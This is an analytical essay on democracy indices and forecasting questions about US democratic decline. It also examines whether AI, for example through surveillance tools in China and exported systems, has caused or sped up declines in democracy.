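Canada's EIU score rose by 0.40 to 9.08 for 2025, one of the largest gains anywhere, and the country is well within the EIU's "full democracy" category. Its LDI stayed at 0.74, and V-Dem classes it as an electoral democracy, below the top category. The EIU attributed the rise partly to lower perceived corruption, more confidence in government and Canadians' stronger sense of control over their lives. V-Dem's experts rate institutions, so a change in public mood does not necessarily affect the LDI.

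The EIU and V-Dem disagree about whether India is a democracy. The EIU ranks it 47th and calls it a flawed democracy, while V-Dem ranks it 105th and calls it an electoral autocracy.

The publishers' global headlines also conflict. The EIU reported that democracy had stabilized after eight years of decline, Freedom House reported a 20th consecutive year of falling freedom, and Nord and colleagues wrote that democracy for the average person was back to its 1978 level. That last figure weights countries by population. V-Dem's unweighted average across countries barely moved, from 0.374 to 0.372, which is close to the EIU's account.

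### Polity's verdict

A fourth index, Polity, goes much further, and the Center for Systemic Peace, which runs it, states that the United States "is no longer considered a democracy". Polity rates countries from −10 to +10 and treats +6 as the threshold for democracy. It gave the United States +10 in 2015, +8 in 2016, +5 at the end of 2020, +8 again in 2021 and 0 as of January 20, 2025.

The Center for Systemic Peace, which publishes Polity, changed its US coding mainly because of the Supreme Court's ruling of July 1, 2024, which gave presidents broad legal immunity. Polity now codes the president's authority as unlimited, although it still codes US elections as competitive. The center calls the change in presidential authority a "presidential coup", a term the other three publishers do not use in their US assessments.

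The date weakens this verdict as evidence about 2025. January 20 was inauguration day, so the score describes the powers the new president took on, before the events that the other indices' experts rated. "Unlimited" also fits poorly with what followed. Courts blocked several of the administration's actions, though Nord and colleagues report that the administration defied some orders. Pew left Polity out of its charts because the project no longer publishes yearly updates.

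Polity would still matter to a question that accepted any published index. For 2020, "Will a major index stop classing the United States as a democracy?" would have resolved Yes on Polity's rating alone, because the other three indices still placed the country in a democratic category.

### Testing the rules

An author can name one source, or require a result from any one of the three, from two, or from all three. The author can also put the scores on a common scale and average them, or rank the sources and use a lower-ranked one only if those above it have published nothing.

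The table applies each rule to the US data. The middle column gives the first year the US was outside the top category. The last column covers 2011 to 2025, the years for which all three indices have a yearly change. The averaging rule divides each index's change by its usual yearly change, and the question resolves Yes if the mean of the three results is a fall of more than 1.

| Rule | Leaves the top category | Falls by more than its usual yearly change |
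|---|---|---|
| Freedom House only | Never | 2015, 2017, 2020, 2025 |
| V-Dem only | 2025 | 2017, 2024, 2025 |
| EIU only | 2016 | 2011, 2015, 2016, 2020, 2021, 2025 |
| Any one of three | 2016 | 2011, 2015, 2016, 2017, 2020, 2021, 2024, 2025 |
| Two of three | 2025 | 2015, 2017, 2020, 2025 |
| All three | Never | 2025 |
| Average of standardized scores | Depends on the cut-off | 2015, 2016, 2017, 2020, 2025 |
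| Ranked list (V-Dem, EIU, Freedom House) | 2025 | 2017, 2024, 2025 |

An average of the indices has no top category until the author chooses a cut-off. If each score is converted to a 0 to 1 scale and the cut-off is 0.80, the United States drops out of the top category in 2018, returns in 2023 and drops out again in 2024. With a cut-off of 0.75, it drops out only in 2025.

A "two of three" rule needs careful wording. The country was outside the top category of two indices in 2025, but it had left them nine years apart. A question that required two indices to downgrade it in the same year would never have resolved Yes.

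### False alarms, missed cases and delay

There is no true score to check these answers against, but it is reasonable to suspect a false alarm when only one index falls. By that standard, four of the eight Yes answers under "any one of three" are doubtful. Three come from the EIU alone, whose usual yearly change is so small that lowering a single indicator by half a mark is enough for a Yes if nothing else changes. The fourth comes from V-Dem's fall of 0.04 in 2024, which was only 0.02 in the scores as first published.

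The EIU's category can also produce false alarms. France has crossed the threshold of 8 in both directions for years, and it returned to the top category for 2025. If a question about France accepted a downgrade by any one index, it could resolve Yes because of a dip that the EIU reversed a year later.

Requiring all three indices to fall removes most false alarms but misses 2017, when the LDI fell by 0.08 and Freedom House's score fell by three points. The EIU's score had fallen the year before and didn't change in 2017. Indices can record the same decline at slightly different times, so comparing scores two years apart would make the rule less sensitive to these differences. All three scores were lower for 2017 than for 2015.

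The "two of three" rule picks out exactly the same falls as Freedom House alone, including 2017, so on this record the other two sources made no difference to the answers.

The results also depend heavily on the definition of a usual change. The averages above include 2025, which nobody could have known in advance. Without it, all three averages are lower, and one-point losses at Freedom House are large enough to count. The "two of three" rule then also resolves Yes for 2011 and 2016, and even the "all three" rule resolves Yes for 2016 as well as 2025. Under the averaging rule, 2011 misses the threshold by less than 0.01, so rounding alone could reverse that answer. Writing fixed numbers into the criteria, such as a fall of 3 points, 0.05 and 0.10 on the three indices, is safer than leaving an administrator to calculate what is usual.

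Waiting for more sources takes little time in a normal year. V-Dem released its report on March 17, 2026, according to Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026). Free Malaysia Today's *US earns its lowest-ever score on freedom index* (2026) covered Freedom House's scores on March 19, and EIU (2026) announced its results on April 7. A question requiring all three could have resolved Yes three weeks after one that needed only V-Dem. The categories themselves cause a longer delay, and the EIU's downgrade came nine years before V-Dem's because of them.

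A ranked list of sources gives the same answers as its first source while that source keeps publishing, but switching to the next source can change the answer. Suppose a question asks whether the United States will be in the top category for 2030, and the list names V-Dem first and Freedom House second. If V-Dem had placed the United States outside its top category but publishes nothing for 2030, the country could count as inside because Freedom House's top category is wider. The EIU would be a better second choice for this question. For a question about change, the replacement source should supply both years' scores.

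Most questions are easier to forecast when they resolve by one named source, with a carefully chosen fallback, than by a vote among three. Requiring two sources to agree is worthwhile when a false Yes would be harmful, for example if a funder planned to act on the answer.

### Why three indices are not three witnesses

Agreement among indices would be strong evidence if their errors were independent. Suppose each of three indices has a 10% chance in a given year of recording a large fall that didn't happen. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three do so in the same year is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

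Now suppose that alarming news coverage misleads all three panels at once in 5% of years, and that each index makes enough other, independent errors to keep its total error rate at 10%. The chance of a unanimous false alarm rises to about 5%, fifty times what it was when all errors were independent. The "two of three" rule is wrong about 6% of the time instead of 3%. These numbers are invented, but even a modest shared error can remove most of the benefit of adding sources.

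The index reports share sources. The reports by V-Dem and the EIU both discuss the pardons for the January 6 rioters, the use of the National Guard in American cities and the mass departures of federal staff. The reports also cite one another. Nord and colleagues cite Freedom House's country reports on Benin and Mauritius. They support their conclusions about the United States with The Century Foundation's *Century’s New Democracy Meter Shows America Took an Authoritarian Turn in 2025*, which discusses earlier scores from Freedom House and V-Dem. International IDEA's *Global State of Democracy 2025* (2025) quotes Polity's phrase "cusp of autocracy" while noting that its own indices had not yet fully captured the events.

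These citations appear in the publishers' reports, so they don't show that V-Dem's experts copied anyone's ratings. Reading the same news isn't a fault either, since the pardons and departures happened. But as with V-Dem and Bright Line Watch, agreement among panels from one profession does little to rule out a mistake they would all make.

A different kind of evidence would add more than a fourth panel of experts would. A question writer could require both a fall in two indices and an event that anyone can check, such as a postponed national election or a losing president who stays in office. That would protect against shared pessimism among the experts but miss Hadshar's hidden takeover.

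## Forecasting questions that have used democracy scores

Forecasters have been predicting democracy scores on public platforms since at least May 2020. Metaculus rewards them with points and occasional prizes. Manifold is a prediction market where people trade with play money and often resolve the questions they write. Kalshi is a regulated American exchange where people trade with dollars. On Manifold and Kalshi, a Yes contract pays a fixed sum if the event happens, so a price of 30% of that sum suggests roughly a 30% chance. Many of the questions use the EIU's index, perhaps because its 0 to 10 scale and named categories fit easily into a headline.

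### The EIU score on Metaculus

*What will the global average Democracy Index score be for 2021?* (Cato, 2021), a Metaculus question, is one of the few that have already resolved. Its 48 forecasters settled on 5.35, and the EIU's figure was 5.28. The 2020 average had been 5.37, so they expected almost no change, but the score fell by 0.09. Their forecast was slightly more accurate than repeating the 2020 figure would have been. The question left little room for dispute because its title named the year and a single published number answered it.

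The year is less clear in Metaculus' *What will be the Democracy Index of the United States in 2040?* (2020). Metaculus has scheduled it to resolve on August 1, 2040, when the newest score would normally be the one for 2039. "In 2040" could therefore mean the year the score is published or the year it describes.

A related Metaculus question, *Will the United States drop below a 7 in the Democracy index by 2040?*, resolves yes if the score is below 7 in any year up to 2040. That should be at least as likely as a score below 7 in 2040 itself, but the forecasts in January 2025 contradicted this. Forecasters gave a 30% chance of a score below 7 in any year, while their forecasts of the 2040 score had a median of 7.30 and a lower quartile of 6.55, which implies about a 40% chance of a score below 7 that year. By the autumn both probabilities were about 48%, which is possible but still odd, since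 the first question covers many more years. Only a few dozen people had answered either question, and they were not all the same people.

Forecasters also expected the US score to fall quickly. In September 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for 2026 was 7.2. The EIU has since published a score of 7.65 for 2025, so the score would have to fall another 0.45 points in one year to match the forecast, more than twice as much as it fell in 2025.

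### Categories on Manifold

Manifold's question *Will the Economist Intelligent Unit stop classifying the United States as a democracy before 2030?* counts only reports published before January 1, 2030. The report covering 2029 will come out too late, so a collapse that year would not count. The market stood at 18% in October 2025, when the latest US score was 7.85. To resolve Yes, the score had to fall by at least 1.85, to 6.00 or lower, within four editions. It had fallen by 0.37 in the previous 18 years, so 18% looks high. Only about 20 people had traded in the market.

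The writer Alyssa Vance argued that most democratic Western countries would quite likely become fascist dictatorships within a decade. A Manifold question based on that prediction, *Will the majority of Western democracies cease to be de facto democratic by 2034?*, lists 30 countries and resolves Yes if the EIU places a majority of them in its hybrid or authoritarian categories in the same edition. Under its rules, if the Netherlands annexed New Zealand, the enlarged country would count as two. A hybrid regime need not be a fascist dictatorship, and the question's author conceded that the market might not match Vance's meaning. One trader explained his No bet by suggesting that if a fascist state controlled the place where the index was published, the index would probably rate that state a democracy.

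The answer to a question based on V-Dem's categories can change abruptly when one large country is reclassified. In September 2025, the median forecast for that year on Metaculus' *How many people will be living in liberal democracies in the world* was 1.09 billion. V-Dem placed 7% of the world's people, about 570 million, in liberal democracies for 2025. If the question follows V-Dem's classes, the median forecast was about 520 million too high, and the reclassification of the United States accounts for about two-thirds of that error.

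A safer design uses a category as one of several tests. Manifold's *Will the United States become a dictatorship by 2100?* takes its criteria from a Metaculus question and requires two of six conditions. One is a downgrade by Freedom House or the EIU. Others include a suspension of the Constitution for more than 365 days and the end of presidential term limits. Harsh ratings from one panel of experts in a single year therefore could not resolve the question on their own.

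### Kalshi's ladder of EIU scores

Kalshi offers several contracts on how low the US score will go between 2025 and 2028. Each has its own line, and one year below the line is enough for Yes. PredictMarketCap's *Will the US fall below 7.80 during the Trump Administration*, a page that republishes market prices, recorded these on March 18, 2026, about three weeks before the EIU released its score for 2025:

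| Line | Price on March 18 | After the 2025 score of 7.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 7.80 | 96% | Crossed |
| Below 7.75 | 96% | Crossed |
| Below 7.70 | 83% | Crossed |
| Below 7.60 | 77% | Not yet crossed |
| Below 7.50 | 66% | Not yet crossed |

A ladder of contracts gives more information than a single contract. The gap between the last two prices implies an 11% chance that the lowest score of the period will be at least 7.50 but below 7.60. The bottom price implies that traders saw about a two-in-three chance of the score falling below 7.50 by 2028.

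The EIU's 2025 score for the United States was 0.05 above the 7.60 threshold. A half-point reduction on any one of the index's 60 indicators would have lowered the score by at least 0.06, enough to cross it. Traders who bet that the score would cross the threshold have three more scores to wait for. If the contract had covered only 2025, they would have lost because of a difference too small to be meaningful evidence about American democracy.

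PredictMarketCap's heading gives the threshold as 7.80, but the rule below it gives 7.75. "Between 2025 and 2028" could refer to the years the scores describe or the years the EIU publishes them. The listed end date of May 17, 2029 suggests the first reading, because the score for 2028 should be out by then.

Kalshi's contract on Iran has a worse defect. According to the copy of its terms in Solflare's *Will Iran become a democracy in 2026?*, it resolves Yes if the EIU gives Iran at least 6.00 for 2026. But the EIU classes a country with exactly 6.00 as a hybrid regime, so the contract could resolve Yes without the EIU classing Iran as a democracy. The terms also name the *Statistical Review of World Energy*, a compilation of energy data, as the source that verifies the result. ClearMarket's *Will Iran become a democracy by the end of 2026?* lists the same source but grades the contract A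 for clarity. Naming the wrong source may do no harm, since the rule itself names the EIU report, and in a filing for a different contract Kalshi reserves the right to replace a source that has become unreliable. Traders still have to trust Kalshi to interpret its terms sensibly.

### An index made of events

Metaculus and Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who survey academics about US democracy, have built a measure that doesn't depend on a democracy score. According to Metaculus' *U.S. Democracy Threat Index* (2025), Bright Line Watch chose 39 indicators in six areas, and each became a question about whether a specific event will happen within a two-year period. The current periods are 2025–26 and 2027–28. The events include a losing presidential candidate refusing to concede before the electors meet, and US authorities transferring a current or former citizen to a prison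 abroad.

The index is the average of the 39 probabilities:

index = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₃₉) / 39

An event that has happened counts as 100%, and one that has not happened by the deadline counts as 0%. If eight events have happened and the other 31 have an average probability of 20%, the index is (8 + 6.2) / 39, or about 36%. If one of those 31 then happens, the index rises by about two points. At the end of the period, the index equals the percentage of the listed events that took place.

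Multiplying the index by 39 gives the number of events forecasters expect. According to *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the forecast for 2027–28 fell from a peak of 47% in late 2025 to 39% in early 2026, or from about 18 expected events to about 15.

This design has several advantages over an expert score. Anyone can see which questions moved the index, and it can change on the day of a court ruling instead of the following March. The essay points out that the index also responds to danger before anything has happened. If the chance of a cancelled election rises from 10% to 50%, the index goes up by a point, while an expert who rates only what has happened may have no reason to change the score. Forecasts can also be checked against outcomes. If events that forecasters gave a 20% chance happen half the time, the forecasts were visibly wrong,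 whereas no later event can prove that a rating of 60 out of 100 should have been 55.

The drawback is that this method ignores how serious each event is. A losing candidate's refusal to concede counts as much as the approval of a $5 billion merger after a $1 million payment to a group linked to the president. The question about sending citizens to a foreign prison resolves Yes after one case, and a thousand more would not change the result. V-Dem's experts can at least record that something has become much worse.

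Choosing the events also takes judgment. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that the list consisted of things left-wing academics expected the Trump administration to do. He also disputed the "No" recorded for the Biden years on whether the Justice Department had bent its procedures to protect the president's family, citing the plea deal it offered Biden's son. Metaculus replied that Bright Line Watch had criticized Biden too, and that the series would test the group's experts against outcomes. That reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because testing forecasts against outcomes can't show whether the list was fair.

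The choice of events matters most for comparisons with the past. Metaculus filled in answers for 2021–24, but people wrote the questions in 2025 with that year's worries in mind, so the earlier periods could look safer for that reason alone. The essay treats the comparison between 2025–26 and 2027–28 as much more reliable. It also predicts that the bias will fade as the parties' habits change, provided that the list stays the same. However, a fixed list will miss new methods. An AI company that bought influence through payments to the president's allies might trigger one of the corruption questions, but the executives in Hadshar's scenario could avoid every event on the list.

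### Did markets ignore the decline?

Most of these questions take years to resolve, which may make their prices less reliable. *Prediction Markets Are Structurally Inaccurate When Forecasting Democratic Decline* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compared the probabilities for nine questions on October 8, 2025 and March 5, 2026 and found a median change of only three percentage points. It contrasted this change with the 14-point fall in Bright Line Watch's expert rating of US democracy. The post concluded that long-term markets can't price slow decline and that people should rely on experts instead.

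Its main argument is that correcting a long-term market's price ties up money that could earn more elsewhere. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening within four years but trades at 5%. A trader who bets against it puts up 95 cents to gain 5, a return of about 1.3% a year even if the bet succeeds. A savings account may pay more, so traders have little reason to correct the price. The post cites a study by Lionel Page and Robert Clemen of 1,787 markets on Intrade, a former prediction exchange. They found that markets with more than 100 days to run overpriced unlikely events and underpriced likely ones, with errors of about 5 to 11 points.

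Commenters found several problems. Eight of the nine questions were on Metaculus, where forecasters stake nothing, or Manifold, where they stake play money that can't be moved to a savings account. Long-term bets on Manifold do tie up play money that could be used elsewhere on the site, but Manifold long offered loans to reduce this drawback. The ninth question was on Polymarket, a real-money market that was already paying 4% interest on long-term political positions.

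The bias also counts against the post's conclusion. If markets overprice unlikely events, the probability of Trump staying in power past 2028 is lower than the 3% price implies.

A change in probability also can't be subtracted from a change in a rating. Experts could be right to lower their rating by 14 points because the government had defied courts and punished critics, even if the chance of a civil war had risen only from 2% to 3%. The dates don't match either, because the experts' rating had already fallen by April 2025, six months before the market comparison began.

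One commenter also thought that a starting price was wrong. The earlier post that supplied the list, *Prediction markets & many experts think authoritarian capture of the US looks distinctly possible* (2025), supports him, and its figures for the same day differ on three other questions as well:

| Question | Oct. 8, earlier post | Oct. 8, later post | March 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump seriously attempts a third term (Manifold) | 15% | 15% | 18% |
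| Trump attempts a third-term run (Manifold) | 25% | 23% | 20% |
| Trump wins in 2028 (Polymarket) | 3% | 3% | 2% |
| Trump in power past 2028 (Metaculus) | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| EIU stops classing the US as a democracy (Metaculus) | 25% | 25% | 17% |
| US a liberal democracy at the end of Trump's term, by V-Dem (Manifold) | 61% | 69% | 40% |
| "End of Democracy as we know it" (Manifold) | 48% | 26% | 23% |
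| Civil war before 2031 (Metaculus) | 4% | 3% | 3% |
| Civil war before 2030 (Manifold) | 13% | 13% | 8% |

Correcting only the disputed 26% leaves the median movement at three points, and using all the earlier figures raises it to five. On the earlier figures, though, one question moved 25 points toward less danger and another moved 21 points toward more. Six of the nine moved toward less danger, no doubt partly because less time remained for the events to happen.

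The question closest to a democracy score was whether the United States would be a liberal democracy at the end of Trump's term. Its price had dropped sharply, to 40%, twelve days before V-Dem announced that the country had lost that status. Part of the drop may reflect confusion, since a proposed change to the criteria moved the price by 18 points, according to the later post.

The evidence therefore doesn't show that markets ignored democratic decline, and it can't show that experts judged it better, because hardly any of these events have reached their deadlines. It does support caution about very low prices on distant events. In June 2026, traders gave Iran a 7% chance of reaching 6.00 on the EIU's scale within the year, though its recent scores had been around 2.

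### Questions that mention AI

None of these Metaculus, Manifold and Kalshi questions ties a democracy score to AI as a cause. The closest is *Five years after AGI, how much democracy will there be?* by the Metaculus user will_aldred (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly an AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The question is part of Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* series (2024), whose forecasts generally assume that AGI arrives without causing human extinction. AGI's arrival sets the date of the measurement, so a collapse of democracy by that date would count even if a war or an ordinary coup caused it.

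Manifold's *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* names AI as the cause, but it counts events instead of using a score. The Forecasting Research Institute developed the question in a study of which forecasts AI experts found most informative about catastrophic risk. One of the question's five triggers is that AI systems prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy from taking part in a national election. The AI systems must be "responsible" for the exclusion, and that word could cause a dispute. If officials used an AI system to remove voters from the rolls, an administrator would have to decide whether the system or the officials were responsible.

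## Did AI cause the decline in democracy?

Suppose someone had asked in 2024 whether AI would damage democracy in a leading AI country, and had counted any one-year fall of at least 0.10 in the country's LDI as damage. The US score for 2025 would have resolved the question Yes. But Nord and colleagues describe a "rapid and aggressive concentration of powers in the presidency", with weaker checks from Congress and pressure on the media and universities, which could all happen without AI. A democracy score shows that a country has declined, but someone has to work out the cause separately.

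The timing is one reason to doubt that AI explains the global trend. V-Dem's unweighted world average peaked in 2012, ten years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Some governments were using older kinds of AI in the 2010s, such as facial recognition, so AI may have contributed to the decline later, but it is unlikely to have started it.

### Three claims about AI's role

The claim that AI caused a decline could mean that the decline would not have happened without AI, or only that AI made it faster or larger. A weaker claim is that the government used AI but would have done the same damage anyway. The table shows how these claims differ for an invented country whose LDI falls by 0.12, given a question that asks about a fall of at least 0.10.

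| Fall with AI | Fall without AI | AI's role | Answer without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.00 | Necessary for the decline | No |
| 0.12 | 0.08 | Made the decline larger | No |
| 0.12 | 0.12 | Merely used | Yes |

In the middle row, AI accounts for only a third of the decline, but the question would have resolved No without AI. The same difficulty arises when AI only speeds up an event. If AI brings a takeover forward from 2037 to 2033, a question with a 2035 deadline would resolve Yes only because of AI, even though the takeover would have happened anyway.

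Writers often don't specify which claim they mean. *AI and Democracy* (George and Klaus, 2026) describes AI technologies as "entangling with a crisis in democracy", which fits all three rows. Stead and Hobbs require that AI "enables" a group to acquire power, which rules out the last row but may not rule out the middle one.

The second column is the counterfactual, and nobody can observe it. Researchers have several ways to estimate it.

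### Indicators that AI might affect first

One way to test whether AI caused a decline is to check which parts of a country's score fell. V-Dem asks its experts how thoroughly a government monitors political content on social media, how much of it the government censors, and how often the government spreads false information at home. AI makes all three easier. If AI were causing a decline, these indicators might fall soon after a government bought new AI systems, while indicators that the systems could hardly affect held steady.

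In the US decline, legislative constraints fell furthest, which does not fit this pattern. This is evidence against surveillance or propaganda as the main cause, though they could still have played a smaller role.

A fall in the monitoring indicator would not prove much about AI's role either. V-Dem asks what governments do, not which technology they use, and a government can monitor posts by hiring thousands of people to read them. Nord and colleagues report that 32 of the 44 autocratizing governments censor the media, a tactic far older than AI. These digital indicators are also not part of the LDI, so a question author would have to name them separately.

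This approach would also miss the slower routes to power concentration. In *Tearing at the Seams*, von Knebel (2026) reviews explanations of why democracy spread and asks which of those causes would be undermined by advanced AI. He concludes that the main threats are the automation of labor and rising inequality, and that automated armies and cheaper repression contribute. Like Kulveit and colleagues, he argues that citizens could lose influence once rulers no longer need them, even if no one reads their messages. The paper is theoretical and does not test whether this has begun.

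### Comparing countries before and after

Economists often estimate a policy's effect by comparing places that adopted it with places that did not, before and after a set date. They call this difference-in-differences. In an invented example, four countries adopt AI widely in government after 2026, and a larger group does not.

| Country | LDI in 2026 | LDI in 2031 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopter A | 0.80 | 0.78 | −0.02 |
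| Adopter B | 0.75 | 0.72 | −0.03 |
| Adopter C | 0.70 | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| Adopter D | 0.75 | 0.51 | −0.24 |
| Average of adopters | 0.75 | 0.67 | −0.08 |
| Average of non-adopters | 0.60 | 0.57 | −0.03 |

The estimated effect is the adopters' change minus the non-adopters' change:

effect = −0.08 − (−0.03) = −0.05

The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without AI the adopters' average would have fallen by 0.03, as the non-adopters' average did when it went from 0.75 to 0.72. The two groups don't need to start at the same level. Researchers can check whether the groups moved together before 2026, but not whether they would have kept doing so without AI.

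Country D accounts for the whole result. The other three adopters' scores fell by an average of 0.027, slightly less than the non-adopters' scores. If D's president captured the courts without using AI, the estimate of −0.05 does not reflect an effect of AI. One such country would hardly change the estimate if there were a hundred adopters, but only a few countries lead in AI, and the United States and China are far ahead of the rest.

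The estimate can be too large or too small. If most adopters were rich, a financial crisis that hit rich countries hardest would look like an effect of AI. AI could also harm non-adopters, because propaganda and chatbots cross borders, and the method would then understate its effect on adopters. For example, if AI caused 0.02 of the non-adopters' fall of 0.03, its true effect on the adopters was −0.07 rather than the estimated −0.05.

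The causation may also run backward. A leader who already intends to crush the opposition has more reason than others to buy surveillance systems, so adoption can be a symptom of the decline. Experts who are suspicious of AI might also give adopters lower scores, and comparing adopters with non-adopters would not remove that bias.

### A stand-in for one country

Forecasters often care about a single country, usually the United States. To estimate an effect on one country, researchers use a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries chosen to match that country's past scores. Suppose a country scored 0.80, 0.80 and 0.79 in the three years before it adopted AI. Country P scored 0.90, 0.90 and 0.88 in those years, and country Q scored 0.70 each year. A mix of half P and half Q matches the country exactly. If P scores 0.88 and Q scores 0.66 a few years later, the mix scores 0.77. If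 the real country scores 0.70 that year, the estimated effect of adopting AI is −0.07.

The method relaxes the assumption of parallel trends, because the mix of other countries has to follow the country's earlier ups and downs. But the estimated effect of AI still includes the effects of everything else that happened only in that country. This is a serious problem for the US fall in 2025. The next-largest national fall that year was about 0.06, and a weighted average of other countries can't fall by more than the largest fall among them. A mix that matched the United States in 2024 would therefore have left a gap of at least 0.12 in 2025, and that gap would include the whole effect of a change of president.

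Researchers usually test such a gap by repeating the calculation for each comparison country as if it, rather than the United States, had adopted AI. The US gap would almost certainly be the largest, which would confirm that something exceptional happened there but not show what it was.

The choice of comparison countries is also hard to defend, because they should be similar to the United States but unaffected by AI, and people in every rich democracy use much the same AI models. The starting date is hard to defend too. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but the US score rose the following year, from 0.77 to 0.79. An author who chose 2025 instead would get a large estimated effect, mainly because the new president took office that year.

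### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The small number of countries matters less if researchers compare places within one country. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) does this for China and is still the best causal evidence that AI has strengthened a regime. It combines 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with local governments' contracts to buy facial-recognition AI. The data cover 344 prefectures, the administrative level below the province.

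The economists first tested the reverse direction, whether unrest led to more AI purchases. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), AI purchases by police and other security agencies rose by 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. A hidden cause, such as a local boom, might drive both, so the economists also isolated the part of unrest they could predict from weather, such as thunder and rain, combined with whether unrest was occurring elsewhere in China that day. The unrest predicted this way had a larger effect, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

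This result makes the next step harder. Because troubled places buy more AI, a simple comparison could make AI look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues therefore asked whether the same weather produced less unrest in prefectures that had already bought more AI. Leaving out the control variables, their model is:

unrest = a × AI + b × weather + c × (weather × AI)

Here "AI" is the amount that security agencies had bought by the previous quarter, and "weather" is how favorable conditions were to unrest. The estimates were 0.92 for b and −0.23 for c. In a prefecture with an average amount of AI, a one-step improvement in protest weather raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. In a prefecture with one standard deviation more AI, the same improvement raised unrest by 0.69 standard deviations, a quarter less.

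Two further results suggest that AI itself made the difference. Surveillance cameras alone did not reduce unrest, but cameras combined with AI reduced the effect of the weather on unrest by more than half. Police departments that bought AI also hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. This fits the worry that AI lets rulers depend on fewer people who could refuse an order.

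The size of the effect is uncertain. The 95% interval around the basic estimate runs from roughly no reduction to a reduction of about half, although the estimate is somewhat firmer with controls for local population. As a placebo test, the economists looked at AI bought by schools, hospitals and similar bodies, which should not stop protests. The effect there was much smaller (−0.04) and not statistically significant. But the gap between −0.23 and −0.04 is only about 1.5 times its standard error if the two estimates are independent, so the test is weaker than it first looks.

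Although the weather was random, prefectures chose how much AI to buy, and those that bought more may have differed in other ways that also dampened protest. The economists found no sign that past unrest or local officials' career incentives explained the result, but they could not test every other explanation. They also caution that their findings do not mean China owes its stability mainly to AI. Facial recognition in 2020 was a narrow tool compared with today's models, which can read messages and do much of an official's work.

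The study supports the claim that AI made control more effective. Such an effect would not have changed the answer to a forecasting question based on a democracy score, because China's LDI is already among the lowest in the world and has little room to fall.

### Surveillance exports

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy from China in years of unrest, but mature democracies were not.

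The economists also compared the quality of each country's elections at the start and end of the period, using measures such as harassment of the opposition and media bias. Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, election quality declined more in those that bought more Chinese AI during unrest. But this does not show that the AI caused the decline. The pattern was similar, though less certain, for AI from the United States, and these governments also bought more Chinese weapons during unrest. The economists conclude that AI imports and weaker institutions may be "joint outcomes" of a government's move toward tighter control. *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (2024), a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article on their work, also notes that the data alone can't show whether the purchases sped up democratic erosion or the erosion created demand for the AI.

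Their evidence on entrenchment uses V-Dem's data on regime episodes. Of the 21 autocracies and weak democracies that bought an above-median amount of Chinese AI during unrest, one (5%) became a consolidated democracy, compared with five (22%) of the 23 that bought less. If purchases made no difference, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 19% of the time.

This comparison is a suitable way to study entrenchment, because a lower rate of democratization suggests that governments have become harder to replace. A forecaster could use the same outcome in questions about autocracies.

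### Tracing the steps

Investigators can also trace one AI system from its purchase to a political result. For example, police might buy a system, use it to list protesters, and arrest the people on the list, leaving the opposition without organizers at the next election. At each step, the investigator has to ask whether the police could have done the same without the system. If informers had already supplied the same names, the police used AI but it did not cause the arrests.

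*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) provides material for the early steps. The researchers followed six systems through ten stages, from the original idea to testing, oversight and current use. The systems include Flock Safety's license plate readers in the United States, police vans with live facial recognition in Britain, and the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a surveillance system in China. They found similar problems in democracies and autocracies. For example, officials gave administrative data to law enforcement, and the people who were supposed to check a system's output often did not follow the rules for doing so.

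Sania and colleagues state that AI does not create authoritarian practices but can extend their reach, lower their cost and make it harder to hold anyone responsible. In other words, they claim that AI can make a decline in democracy faster or larger. Their method can show how this happens but not how often, because they did not compare the cases they studied with similar systems that did no harm. They also relied on public sources available in English, so they would have missed the systems that governments hid best.

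Tracing the causal steps is more useful than statistics when only one country matters, because it doesn't require a comparison group. But it only supports conclusions about steps that someone has documented. For example, evidence that police misused license plate readers would establish that AI played a part in American surveillance, but it wouldn't explain why Congress became a weaker check on the president.

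### An index of vulnerability to AI

A pilot index from 2026 tries to measure the danger directly. Its score carries the name of CORDA, a student-run group that also offers a fellowship on AI and democracy. The index rates how vulnerable 27 countries are to backsliding that AI makes worse. Higher scores are safer, and they run from 86.2 for Denmark to 28.6 for China. The score is a plain average of five categories, which the authors call drivers:

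- economic inequality, including states that come to rely on AI revenue instead of income tax
- the information environment
- divisions and defections among elites
- the state's capacity to regulate AI
- political polarization

The index is meant to measure exposure before any damage occurs, because its designers expect AI-driven damage to be hard to reverse. It therefore doesn't show that AI has caused a decline in democracy anywhere, and a country could score badly for 20 years and remain a democracy.

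It would also be a poor tool for finding out whether AI causes decline, because existing measures of democracy are among its inputs. Only 29 of its 117 indicators are specific to AI, and the other 88 describe the general health of a democracy. The index includes these general indicators so that a given level of AI counts more heavily against an authoritarian state. If they carried half the weight and an ordinary coup cut them by 40 points, the country's vulnerability score would fall by 20 points although nothing about AI had changed. A researcher who then compared the index with the LDI would find that they moved together, partly because they share inputs.

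The scaling causes another problem for forecasting questions. The authors place each indicator between the lowest and highest values among their countries:

scaled value = (country − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

If the lowest value is 20 and the highest is 100, a country at 60 gets a rescaled score of 0.50. If the lowest value then rises to 40, the country at 60 drops to 0.33 even though its own value hasn't changed. A question about change over time would need fixed end points for the scale.

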